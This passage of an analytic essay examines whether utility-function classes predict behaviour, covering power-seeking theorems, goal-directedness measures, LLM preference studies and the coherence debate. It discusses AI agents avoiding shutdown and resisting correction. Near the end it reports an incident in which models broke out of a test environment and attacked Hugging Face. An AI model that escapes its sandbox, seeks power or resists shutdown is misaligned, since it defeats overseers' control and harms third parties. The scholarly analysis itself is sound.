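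Suppose an agent wants paperclips in a factory and doesn't care about a nearby forest. It has 3 units of energy, each enough for one paperclip, and doesn't need them until evening. If it uses 2 units to build solar panels in the forest, it gets those 2 back by evening plus 5 more, so it can make 8 paperclips instead of 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns whatever it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about never makes its overall strategy worse, if the plan uses only resources that are otherwise idle.

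An agent that wants no more than three paperclips gains nothing from the panels, and neither does an agent with a constant utility function, so the assumption that extra resources are needed excludes both. The conclusion holds for every agent that satisfies the assumption, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems allow a minority of exceptions.

### The twitching robot again

How these approaches treat Shah's robot depends on what its utility function can take as input. Turner and colleagues define utility over states only, so the robot is again indifferent to twitching if its twitches leave no trace in the state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also can't represent a robot that values twitching itself, unless the final state records the twitches. But their model rules out twitching if it uses energy the robot needs for its best strategy elsewhere.

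If utility may depend on the whole history, counting gives a different answer. Suppose the robot has three steps, and at each one it can twitch left, twitch right or break down for good. There are 15 possible histories. One begins with a breakdown, seven begin with a left twitch and seven with a right twitch. If each history is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, there is a 14/15 chance that it doesn't break down at the first step, but it is equally likely to twitch left or right.

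The robot still breaks down eventually in 7 of the 15 histories. Gallow makes a similar point with Russian roulette. An agent can end the game safely, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Most plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires is likely to play. So a bias towards actions that allow more choices later is not a bias towards survival.

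### How many outcomes are there?

Gallow distinguishes "small worlds", where different actions can lead to the same outcome, from "grand worlds", where an outcome also includes what the agent chose. If an agent can choose an apple, a banana or a coin toss between them, the toss can be strictly best in a grand world but not in a small one.

Gallow shows that when the utilities in a grand world are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread, actions that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. The utility of a sure outcome varies more than the average of two utilities, so it is more often very high or very low. In the fruit example, the toss is best about 30% of the time and each sure fruit about 35%. Gallow also proves that when a grand-world menu has three actions, each is best at least 25% of the time.

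Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the counting argument to challenge the claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

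If agents would do this, designers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad sympathises with the alternative, that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does, and we can't expect an agent to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

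The simple choice between left and right has the same problem. If going left offers three versions of x that differ only in the colour of a screen, left leads to three of the five outcomes. A modeller can avoid this by always giving the three versions the same utility, which restores the 2/3 probability of going right. But if y and z also differ only in colour, the same rule makes the two directions equally likely. The modeller therefore has to know which differences agents are likely to care about before counting outcomes.

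### Which distribution?

After settling the outcomes, the modeller still has to choose a distribution over utility functions. In the example with x, y and z, many distributions give the same prediction. If indifferent agents toss a coin, the chance of going right is exactly 2/3 under any distribution that treats the three outcomes alike and gives constant functions no probability.

For other choices it matters a great deal. Tarsney considers an agent that can either remove one outcome from a lottery, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

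| Agent | Removes one outcome | Triples one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to remove the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to raise the chance of the one good outcome. Treating the outcomes alike doesn't show which kind of agent is more common. This is why, as Tarsney proves, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

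Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find and asked critics which they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who calls power-seeking "likely" without naming a distribution, but the most natural distribution may still not describe real agents accurately.

### Having options and taking power from others

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that their definition of power covers the ability to achieve any goal, including helping people or saving whales. An agent that wants money may still refuse to rob a bank because the robbery would damage its other goals.

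Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Agents that are not random draws

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent maximises its own utility function, not permutations of it. For example, someone might be able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways of reassigning the four values. Adding more crimes to the list would lower that share, but it wouldn't make this person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of a capable agent that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

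Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They write that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) makes the stronger claim that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with ours. That follows only if training tends to produce goals like most of those counted.

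Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to many agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. This makes the result more relevant to trained systems, but it is still based on counting possible parameter settings, and training doesn't sample those settings at random.

The choice between left and right shows how strongly training would have to favour x. Suppose training makes x ten times as likely as either y or z to be the agent's favourite. The agent then goes left with probability 10/12, or about 83%. If going right led to a million outcomes instead of just y and z, left would be the better guess only if x were more than a million times as likely as each of them. That sounds impossible if training has to teach the agent to reject the alternatives one at a time. It is much easier if the agent learns a general reason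 to reject them all, as the person in Thorstad's example has done with crimes.

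## How can the predictive force of a class be measured for imperfect agents?

A mouse can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If the mouse has stable tastes and maximises exactly, going away from the cheese once shows that it doesn't prefer getting the cheese, and going towards it once shows that it doesn't prefer missing it. After one of each, the only utility function that still fits is one that is indifferent between getting the cheese and missing it. But a bet that the mouse will go towards the cheese still wins 80% of the time.

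In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which scores how well a utility function predicts one agent's choices, including its mistakes. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Like MEG, Selten's measure of predictive success compares a class with chance, but it counts agents that pass or fail an exact test.

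### Scoring the mouse

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the utility function gives 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A mouse that gets the cheese with probability q has an expected utility of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the attainable expected utilities range from −1 to 1.

For each attainable value, we then find the most random policy that attains it. We measure randomness by *entropy*, the average of −ln(probability) over the actions the agent takes, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always finding it when it is on the left and finding it 60% of the time when it is on the right. That policy has an entropy of 0.34. Finding the cheese 80% of the time on each side has an entropy of 0.50, so it is the better guess if we know only how often the mouse succeeds.

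In a single decision, these most random policies choose action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)),

where the sum runs over every action b on the menu. The number β describes how strongly the agent favours better actions. At zero it chooses uniformly, meaning that every action is equally likely. As β grows, the agent almost always takes the best action, and if β is negative it favours worse ones.

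Next we pick the value of β that gives the mouse's actual choices the highest average log probability. Here β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the model predicts a turn towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

For a perfect mouse, the best prediction is that it always goes to the cheese. This prediction has a log probability of zero, so the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Suppose each mouse makes ten choices and the first gets the cheese in eight of them. The best-fitting model gives the first mouse's choices about 7 times the probability that uniform guessing does, compared with 1,024 times for the perfect mouse.

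When an agent makes a series of decisions, the gains add up, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A computer can find β by comparing the model's expected utility with the agent's, raising β if the agent does better and lowering it if the agent does worse. The prediction is best when the two expected utilities are equal.

Choosing β separately for each utility function also makes the scale of utilities irrelevant. With β fixed at 1, the perfect mouse's average log probability would be −0.13 under the original function and −0.018 under the same function doubled, although the two functions describe the same preferences. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such regular failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that one could give the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance.

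### The necessary condition in graded form

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function whose value it can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that attains it is uniform. The best prediction is therefore no better than uniform guessing, whatever the system does.

This is the condition that every member must have positive spread, applied to one member at a time. The theorem is about utilities that don't depend causally on the agent's decisions, but its proof works whenever all actions have equal expected utility. So the agent that was indifferent between £5 for certain and a coin toss for £10 also scores zero.

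The score also shows how informative a member is when it isn't flat. If an agent always takes one of k equally good best actions from a menu of n, its score is

ln(n/k).

With ten actions, the score is 2.30 if only one is best, 0.69 if five are, and 0.11 if nine are. It is zero if all ten are equally good, because the utility function then rules out none of them.

Positive spread does not guarantee a positive score. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, just like a mouse that moves at random. Its score for any function of the cheese is therefore zero, although its movements are perfectly predictable. A member of the class scores above zero only if the agent's expected utility under it differs from what uniform choice would give.

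Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the theorem on a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They say whether the theorem covers this mouse depends on how we formalise the example. That is true of the theorem's causal wording, but not of the score, which is zero if both directions are worth the same. They also object that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so the mouse would count as maximally goal-directed. It is more natural to read zero as an absence of evidence, because nothing the mouse could do would show whether it wanted to end up in the black hole.

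### Several possible utility functions

The score of a class of utility functions is the highest score of any function in it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that there are effectively only three utility functions over whether the mouse gets the cheese: one that ranks getting it higher, one that ranks not getting it higher, and one that ranks them equally. For the 80% mouse, the first two both score 0.19, because β can be negative, and the third scores zero, so the class scores 0.19.

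If agents maximise exactly, the constant function permits every action. Here it predicts uniform choice, which every other member of the class already predicts when β is zero, so adding it never changes the score. A modeller can therefore include it, and an indifferent agent that chooses at random will correctly score zero.

This holds for the agent's true probabilities, but a short record can mislead. A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin and happens to get the cheese seven times out of ten appears to score 0.08. About a third of coin-tossing mice would get the cheese at least seven times or at most three times in ten trials.

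Adding utility functions to a class never lowers its score, because the modeller picks the best member after seeing the behaviour, whereas under the exact test it can only make the class permit more behaviour. A high score is therefore informative only if other behaviour would have scored lower.

The extreme case is a class whose utility functions may depend on the agent's own actions and observations. The mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69, because some function in the class gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right. For any deterministic policy, Shah's construction gives a utility function that makes that policy uniquely optimal. If his robot twitches left or right three times by any fixed rule, it scores 3 ln 2, or 2.08.

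With an unlimited class, a partly random policy scores below the maximum by exactly its entropy, so the score measures only how predictable the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model for utility functions of the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. They propose letting utility depend only on variables that exclude the actions, such as the agent's position, and mention penalizing complicated functions as an alternative.

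The modeller doesn't have to know the agent's final goal to choose these variables. Suppose an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent then scores at least as high for the class of all utility functions of tomorrow's state as for the class of all utility functions of next week's state. This is because the modeller can assign each possible state tomorrow the expected utility of what follows from it.

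### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 0.3 chance of carrying it one extra square up. The reward is 10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

They calculated one score for this reward function and another for a class of utility functions of the agent's square. A small neural network represented the class, and the computer adjusted it to predict the agent as well as possible. In the first experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy except for a certain proportion of random moves:

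| Probability of a random move | Score for the actual reward | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the agent becomes more random. But the class predicts the agent much better than the actual reward does, even when only a tenth of the moves are random. A likely reason is that the model assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this agent is as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on whether the agent's mistakes fit the model.

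In the second experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy and the goal grew from one square to four:

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. As the goal grows from one square to three, the score for the actual reward falls by more than half, then rises slightly at four, while the score for the class hardly changes. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does. The best-scoring member of a class therefore need not be the function the agent was maximising.

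With one goal square, the class scores lower than the actual reward. The search can stop before it finds the best member, so the figures in the last column are lower bounds.

### What the score leaves out

These experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

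A low score may only mean that the modeller measured the wrong variable, because an agent can be strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the agent reaches. Two policies that differ only in the starting square can have very different scores if they lead the agent to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could distinguish real goals from functions that happen to fit, and that examining an agent's internal workings might do so more reliably.

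Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Utility functions for these three goals get the same score if they make the same predictions in every situation the mouse faces. Partly for this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be an objective property of a system, only a measure of how well a formal model fits it. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

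### Agents against devices

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, because a system without goals can still be regular enough to predict much better than chance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead compare a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one. They give each explanation a prior probability of 1/2 and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

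Their system moves around a grid that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The agent hypothesis has a class of four utility functions, each rewarding the system for reaching one balloon. The agent takes a best action most of the time and errs at an unknown rate, and the calculation averages over all possible rates. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends only on the system's last move and on what is in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices of this kind, and the calculation also allows for noisy ones.

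The next table gives −ln(probability) for three of their trajectories, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column gives the same measure for uniform guessing among the four directions.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 | 91.5 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 138.6 |

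The circling system is almost certainly a device. The system that reaches the blue balloon is almost certainly an agent, although the shortest route takes only 36 steps. The random system has a 0.92 probability of being a device, but this means little because uniform guessing predicts its behaviour better than either hypothesis.

A utility function that favours the squares on the circling system's loop would have a MEG score above zero, because it predicts the system's behaviour better than uniform guessing does. MEG does not compare the utility function with a simple reflex, which might predict the behaviour better still.

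Whether Orseau and colleagues classify a system as an agent or a device also depends on the class. They classify a system that turns whenever it meets a wall as a device, though they acknowledge that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. No member of their class rewards avoiding walls. Another system heads for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. If an agent must keep a single goal, the device explanation scores 64.5 and the agent explanation 92.1, where lower is better. If the agent may occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation's score drops to 30.3, well below the device explanation's.

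The device hypothesis needs limits too. If every program counts as a device, so does one that plans a route to a balloon, and assuming goals can then never improve predictions by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time, so that a device that imitates a planner receives a large penalty.

### Language models with a given goal

Researchers have begun to make similar measurements on language models. The simplest class has one member, the task that the researchers set. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use such a class, but they try to separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort. Their score is

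(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's skills − random result).

If random towers average 15 cm, full use of a model's skills would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. When the model can't affect the result, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, so the necessary condition applies here too.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, so measuring several times gives a more accurate estimate. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's skill by asking it only to measure a block. They tested eight models in spring 2025, and every one took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only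 a little.

A class with only one utility function can't show whether a model lacks a goal or has a different one. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square in a grid and compared its moves with the shortest routes. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. These mistakes looked like traces of another goal, and a utility function that also gave some value to keys would predict them better than random error does. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and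 the model's moves broadly agreed with that map even where they weren't optimal.

### Language models with unknown tastes

Other researchers leave the goal open and test whether any member of a class fits. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing this with GARP, which assumes only that the model's utility function is locally non-satiated. Andrews grades violations by the *critical cost efficiency index*, the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget in the comparisons so that no violation remains. For the shopper who bought (4, 2) and then (2, 4), each basket would have cost £8 out of £10 on the other day, so the index is 0.8. An earlier experiment that Andrews reviews found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects richer menus to be more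 demanding.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines language models' choices between risky portfolios. Quadratic utility, a narrower class, describes these choices fairly well. But the models often weight two identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions change, which no utility function of the portfolios alone can explain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise reports that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

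Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assume much less about the shape of the utility function. They collected 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs. Each outcome x has its own average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x). The model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

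where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If all the averages are equal, every choice is a coin toss, so the constant function is again harmless.

With a free value for every outcome, the class can fit any single choice, so the test is whether values fitted to some pairs predict the choices in other pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, while coin tosses would produce one a quarter of the time. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels out any preference for the option listed first, but a model that always picks the first option then counts as indifferent.

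Asking for amounts of money makes the test stricter. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also let each item take any value, but assume that an offer's utility is this value minus the price. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $450 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also estimate that, starting from equal prices, the first could rise by $50 before the traveller became indifferent. Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with 15 answers to each question. They compared the average answers so that random variation alone wouldn't count as inconsistency.

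No model passed. Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of the direct comparisons differed significantly from the difference between the two separate valuations. The best-fitting values missed the average answers by 2–6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, the model clearly favoured one offer when asked to compare them directly and the other when it valued them separately. The models' answers don't fit this class, which excludes people whose willingness to pay depends on their wealth, but this doesn't show that the models rank the items inconsistently. Ford and colleagues add that people are inconsistent too, and that nobody has yet asked people the same questions for comparison.

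A class that predicts choices very well on one kind of menu may predict nothing on another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to fit values for seven newer models. The fitted values predicted 94% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

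If the fitted values also governed effort, the models should have worked harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred that work only 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, since work written after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 77% of comparisons. In the prompt's scenario, better work made the preferred outcome more likely, so the fitted utility functions had positive spread over levels of effort, but they didn't predict how well the models wrote.

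## What reason is there to think an agent's utility function lies in a given class?

A modeller can choose any class, but the agent doesn't have to respect the choice. Hoagy raises this as an objection to the whole approach. If decision makers can use a function from outside the class and "laugh at our Dutch books", it isn't clear what the class is for. (A Dutch book is a set of bets or trades that is certain to lose money overall, like the money pump with the three fruits.)

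Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives the everyday example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up where they started with less money. If the airline assumed that its customers care only about their location and bank balance, it would conclude that it had money-pumped this one. But the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, so the airline's assumption would be wrong.

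When behaviour doesn't fit a class, either the agent has failed to maximise its utility or the modeller has picked the wrong class. To conclude that the agent has failed, the modeller needs an independent reason to think the agent's utility function belongs to the class.

### Hoagy's tentative answers

Hoagy suggests that some classes may be natural for some kinds of agent. For example, we might expect certain systems to gain control over the variables that matter to them. If a system cares about a variable and can control it, its actions change its expected utility, so its utility function has positive spread. The modeller still has to find out which variable the system cares about and whether it wants more or less of it.

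Another suggestion comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Hoagy thinks we might interpret such a system as maximising its power to predict a fixed set of information streams, which would give it a utility function of a particular kind. But if this means minimising surprise, people would want to live in dark, silent rooms, and few do. The modeller would have to add preferences for particular kinds of input, which widens the class again.

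Finally, Hoagy suggests that people simplify what they evaluate. Someone choosing between two jobs might compare the pay, the hours and the commute, and ignore all the other ways the next ten years could differ. If everyone's utility function depends on a few features like these, and people's decisions affect those features, then a fairly narrow class could cover everyone and still rule out some behaviour. Hoagy thinks this simplification could also explain why people might want to make themselves more consistent. On this view, utility theory alone doesn't imply that wish.

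Hoagy offers no evidence for these conjectures. The last one would fail for Maurice, because a modeller who lists only the places he could go leaves out his fear of looking like a coward.

### The rock

If any behaviour maximises some utility function, then a rock's behaviour does too. Hoagy replies that the class needed to represent a rock's "decisions" is too broad, given how little freedom to act a rock has, so the model predicts nothing. Hoagy adds that utility is a way of representing decisions and that a rock doesn't make any. Hoagy isn't sure how we know this, but doesn't think we can learn it from utility theory.

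If a rock can only lie there, its menu contains one action, and every utility function is constant on that menu. Even a class with a single member would then rule out no behaviour, so the breadth of the class isn't really the problem.

A modeller could instead pretend that the rock can move in any direction, and assume that it wants to be as low as possible. This class does make predictions, and many are right, because rocks roll downhill. But a rock that rolls into a hollow halfway down a hill will stay there, whereas an agent that wanted to be lower would climb over the rim and continue down. Gravity and friction explain both the rolling and the stopping, so the assumption about what the rock wants adds only a false prediction.

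### Can coherence theorems supply the class?

Researchers have had the same argument about advanced AI. Coherence theorems, such as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, connect expected utility maximisation with avoiding certain kinds of inconsistency or loss. Shah used the twitching robot to argue that these theorems don't imply that an intelligent AI will pursue goals, unless we also assume something about what it cares about.

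Shah illustrates how much the assumption matters with the common worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. The worry makes sense only if the function is wrong about something general, such as whether people care about living in the real world. Suppose instead that the function gives 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to the rest, and the designers accidentally give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is also slightly wrong, but the worst it can lead to is a stubbed toe. No coherence theorem implies that an AI's utility function will be of the kind whose errors are general.

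Shah also thinks an agent could be intelligent without having goals. Part of the agent might predict the future very accurately without influencing what the agent does. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that doesn't follow from the theorems.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that Shah was refuting a claim that the theorems' defenders hadn't made. On Kosoy's reading, the defenders assume that the agent has goals and conclude that expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Kosoy agrees that this conclusion is empty unless we also restrict the utility function, and thinks researchers should look for better assumptions. But Kosoy doesn't think we can avoid the subject by building AI without goals, because protecting the world from dangerous AI would probably require systems that make sophisticated long-term plans.

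Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans without trying to gain power or resources. Kosoy didn't think the example was relevant, since Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would build its own model, and any sufficiently good model would imply that resources are useful. Kosoy's argument shows that such a system would know how to gain resources. To predict that it would use this knowledge, we still have to assume something about its utility function, or about the people who follow its plans.

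### Does coherence still push agents towards goals?

Grace has two objections to Shah's argument. The first is that coherence can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because it may still make some behaviour much less likely. The second is that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

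Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the program really wants the user to have a good membership and plenty of money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it has a reason to change by its own standards. This is so even though some utility function, such as one that values only agreeing to offers, fits everything it did.

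Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy where they are, while the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agree.

Grace thinks an agent that resolves conflicts among its preferences will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of trades. Similarly, few agents would become coherent by coming to value their own twitching. Grace also expects the agent to look more goal-directed, because it will waste less.

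This gives a modeller some reason to prefer one class to another, but only given what the agent already wants. As Grace accepts, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent, so incoherence gives it no reason to change, but its owner might want to change it. If the owner refuses to buy a red ball for $13 and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. The owner's preferences then make it likely that later versions will ignore the day of the week.

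Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace points out that people still make the usual Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Where Shah and Grace agree, and what Ngo doubts

Shah replied that Grace's argument works if we assume that the agent cares about something and that what it cares about is probably simple. He was disputing the earlier step, from "this system is superintelligent" to "this system cares about something". He didn't think it was obvious in advance that the first generally intelligent AI wouldn't be an expert system, which answers questions using stored rules and may not care about anything.

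Grace then suggested that coherence leads from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Shah said this was basically right, and the two agreed that the pressure probably disappears for a system with no goals. Grace's summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), likewise finds some pressure towards coherence, and perhaps towards goals, if a system is at least minimally goal-directed to start with.

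Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on the AI Impacts post. He doesn't think anyone knows what it means for a real agent to have a utility function apart from its behaviour. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but suggests that a preference is a tendency to favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that such a tendency is itself a fact about behaviour, so Shah's construction still applies.

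Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean a person has a number of health points. Another commenter replied that if theorems showed doctors how to use such a score to decide which patients to treat first, this would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage" exactly. Ngo agreed that the score could be useful for that, but he worried about someone trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible without understanding cells or metabolism.

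A class of utility functions can therefore predict an agent's choices well enough without showing how the agent works. The gym example depends on more than prediction. Grace tells us what the program wants, so we know that it has made a mistake. An engineer with a real program could offer it a direct swap from the $5 membership to the $6 one. If it refused, that would suggest that its earlier choices were a mistake, but an observer could still say that it treats one large swap differently from three separate offers. To rule out that explanation, the engineer would need to know something about how the program makes decisions or about its training.

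### The argument from training

Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in the second half of 2026, arguing in a comment under Shah's post that Shah's objection misses how coherence arguments work in practice. In reinforcement learning, the trainer usually grades an AI on later outcomes, so a strategy that falls for the money pump will get a lower grade than one that keeps its money. Training will therefore "crush out" preferences for histories of circular trades, just as evolution has left animals that mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

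Yudkowsky's example was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky says models with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

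Long tasks select strongly against arbitrary preferences that make an agent take wrong steps. If a task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and such a preference makes the agent get each step wrong 5% of the time, the agent will complete the task only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). An agent without the preference could complete it every time and would get much better grades.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts, a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the AI and a claim about what a highly capable AI will do if they are. Training on outcomes is a perfectly good reason, and this commenter also expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that reason comes from how developers train their systems. Shah's point was that coherence doesn't provide one.

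To show that the first part isn't automatic, the commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about the fake money and just want the share prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from them. A third commenter answered that the pupils would soon run out of money, after which the players who traded coherently would dominate the market. That seems right, but the pupils still wouldn't want money. Their preferences would only stop affecting prices, because people who trade badly in a market lose their money.

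The exchange was partly about whether "coherence arguments" should include claims about training. This hardly matters to a modeller, since both sides accept that outcome-based training can supply a premise about what the AI wants. How narrow a class of utility functions that premise justifies matters more.

### Which class would training justify?

Suppose a trainer puts a program through many mazes and scores it 1 if it reaches the exit within 20 steps and 0 otherwise. A program that prefers walking in circles will often score 0, so training will tend to remove that preference. But if a maze has two routes of 15 steps each, a program that prefers to turn left scores just as well as one that is indifferent, so training on this score does not select against the preference for turning left.

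Preferences about histories can therefore survive training when they don't lower the agent's score. Shah's construction also survives, because a utility function copied from a policy that always reaches the exit in time makes a perfect score optimal in every maze. Outcome-based training removes inefficient behaviour, but the behaviour that remains still fits functions of the whole history as well as functions of the outcome.

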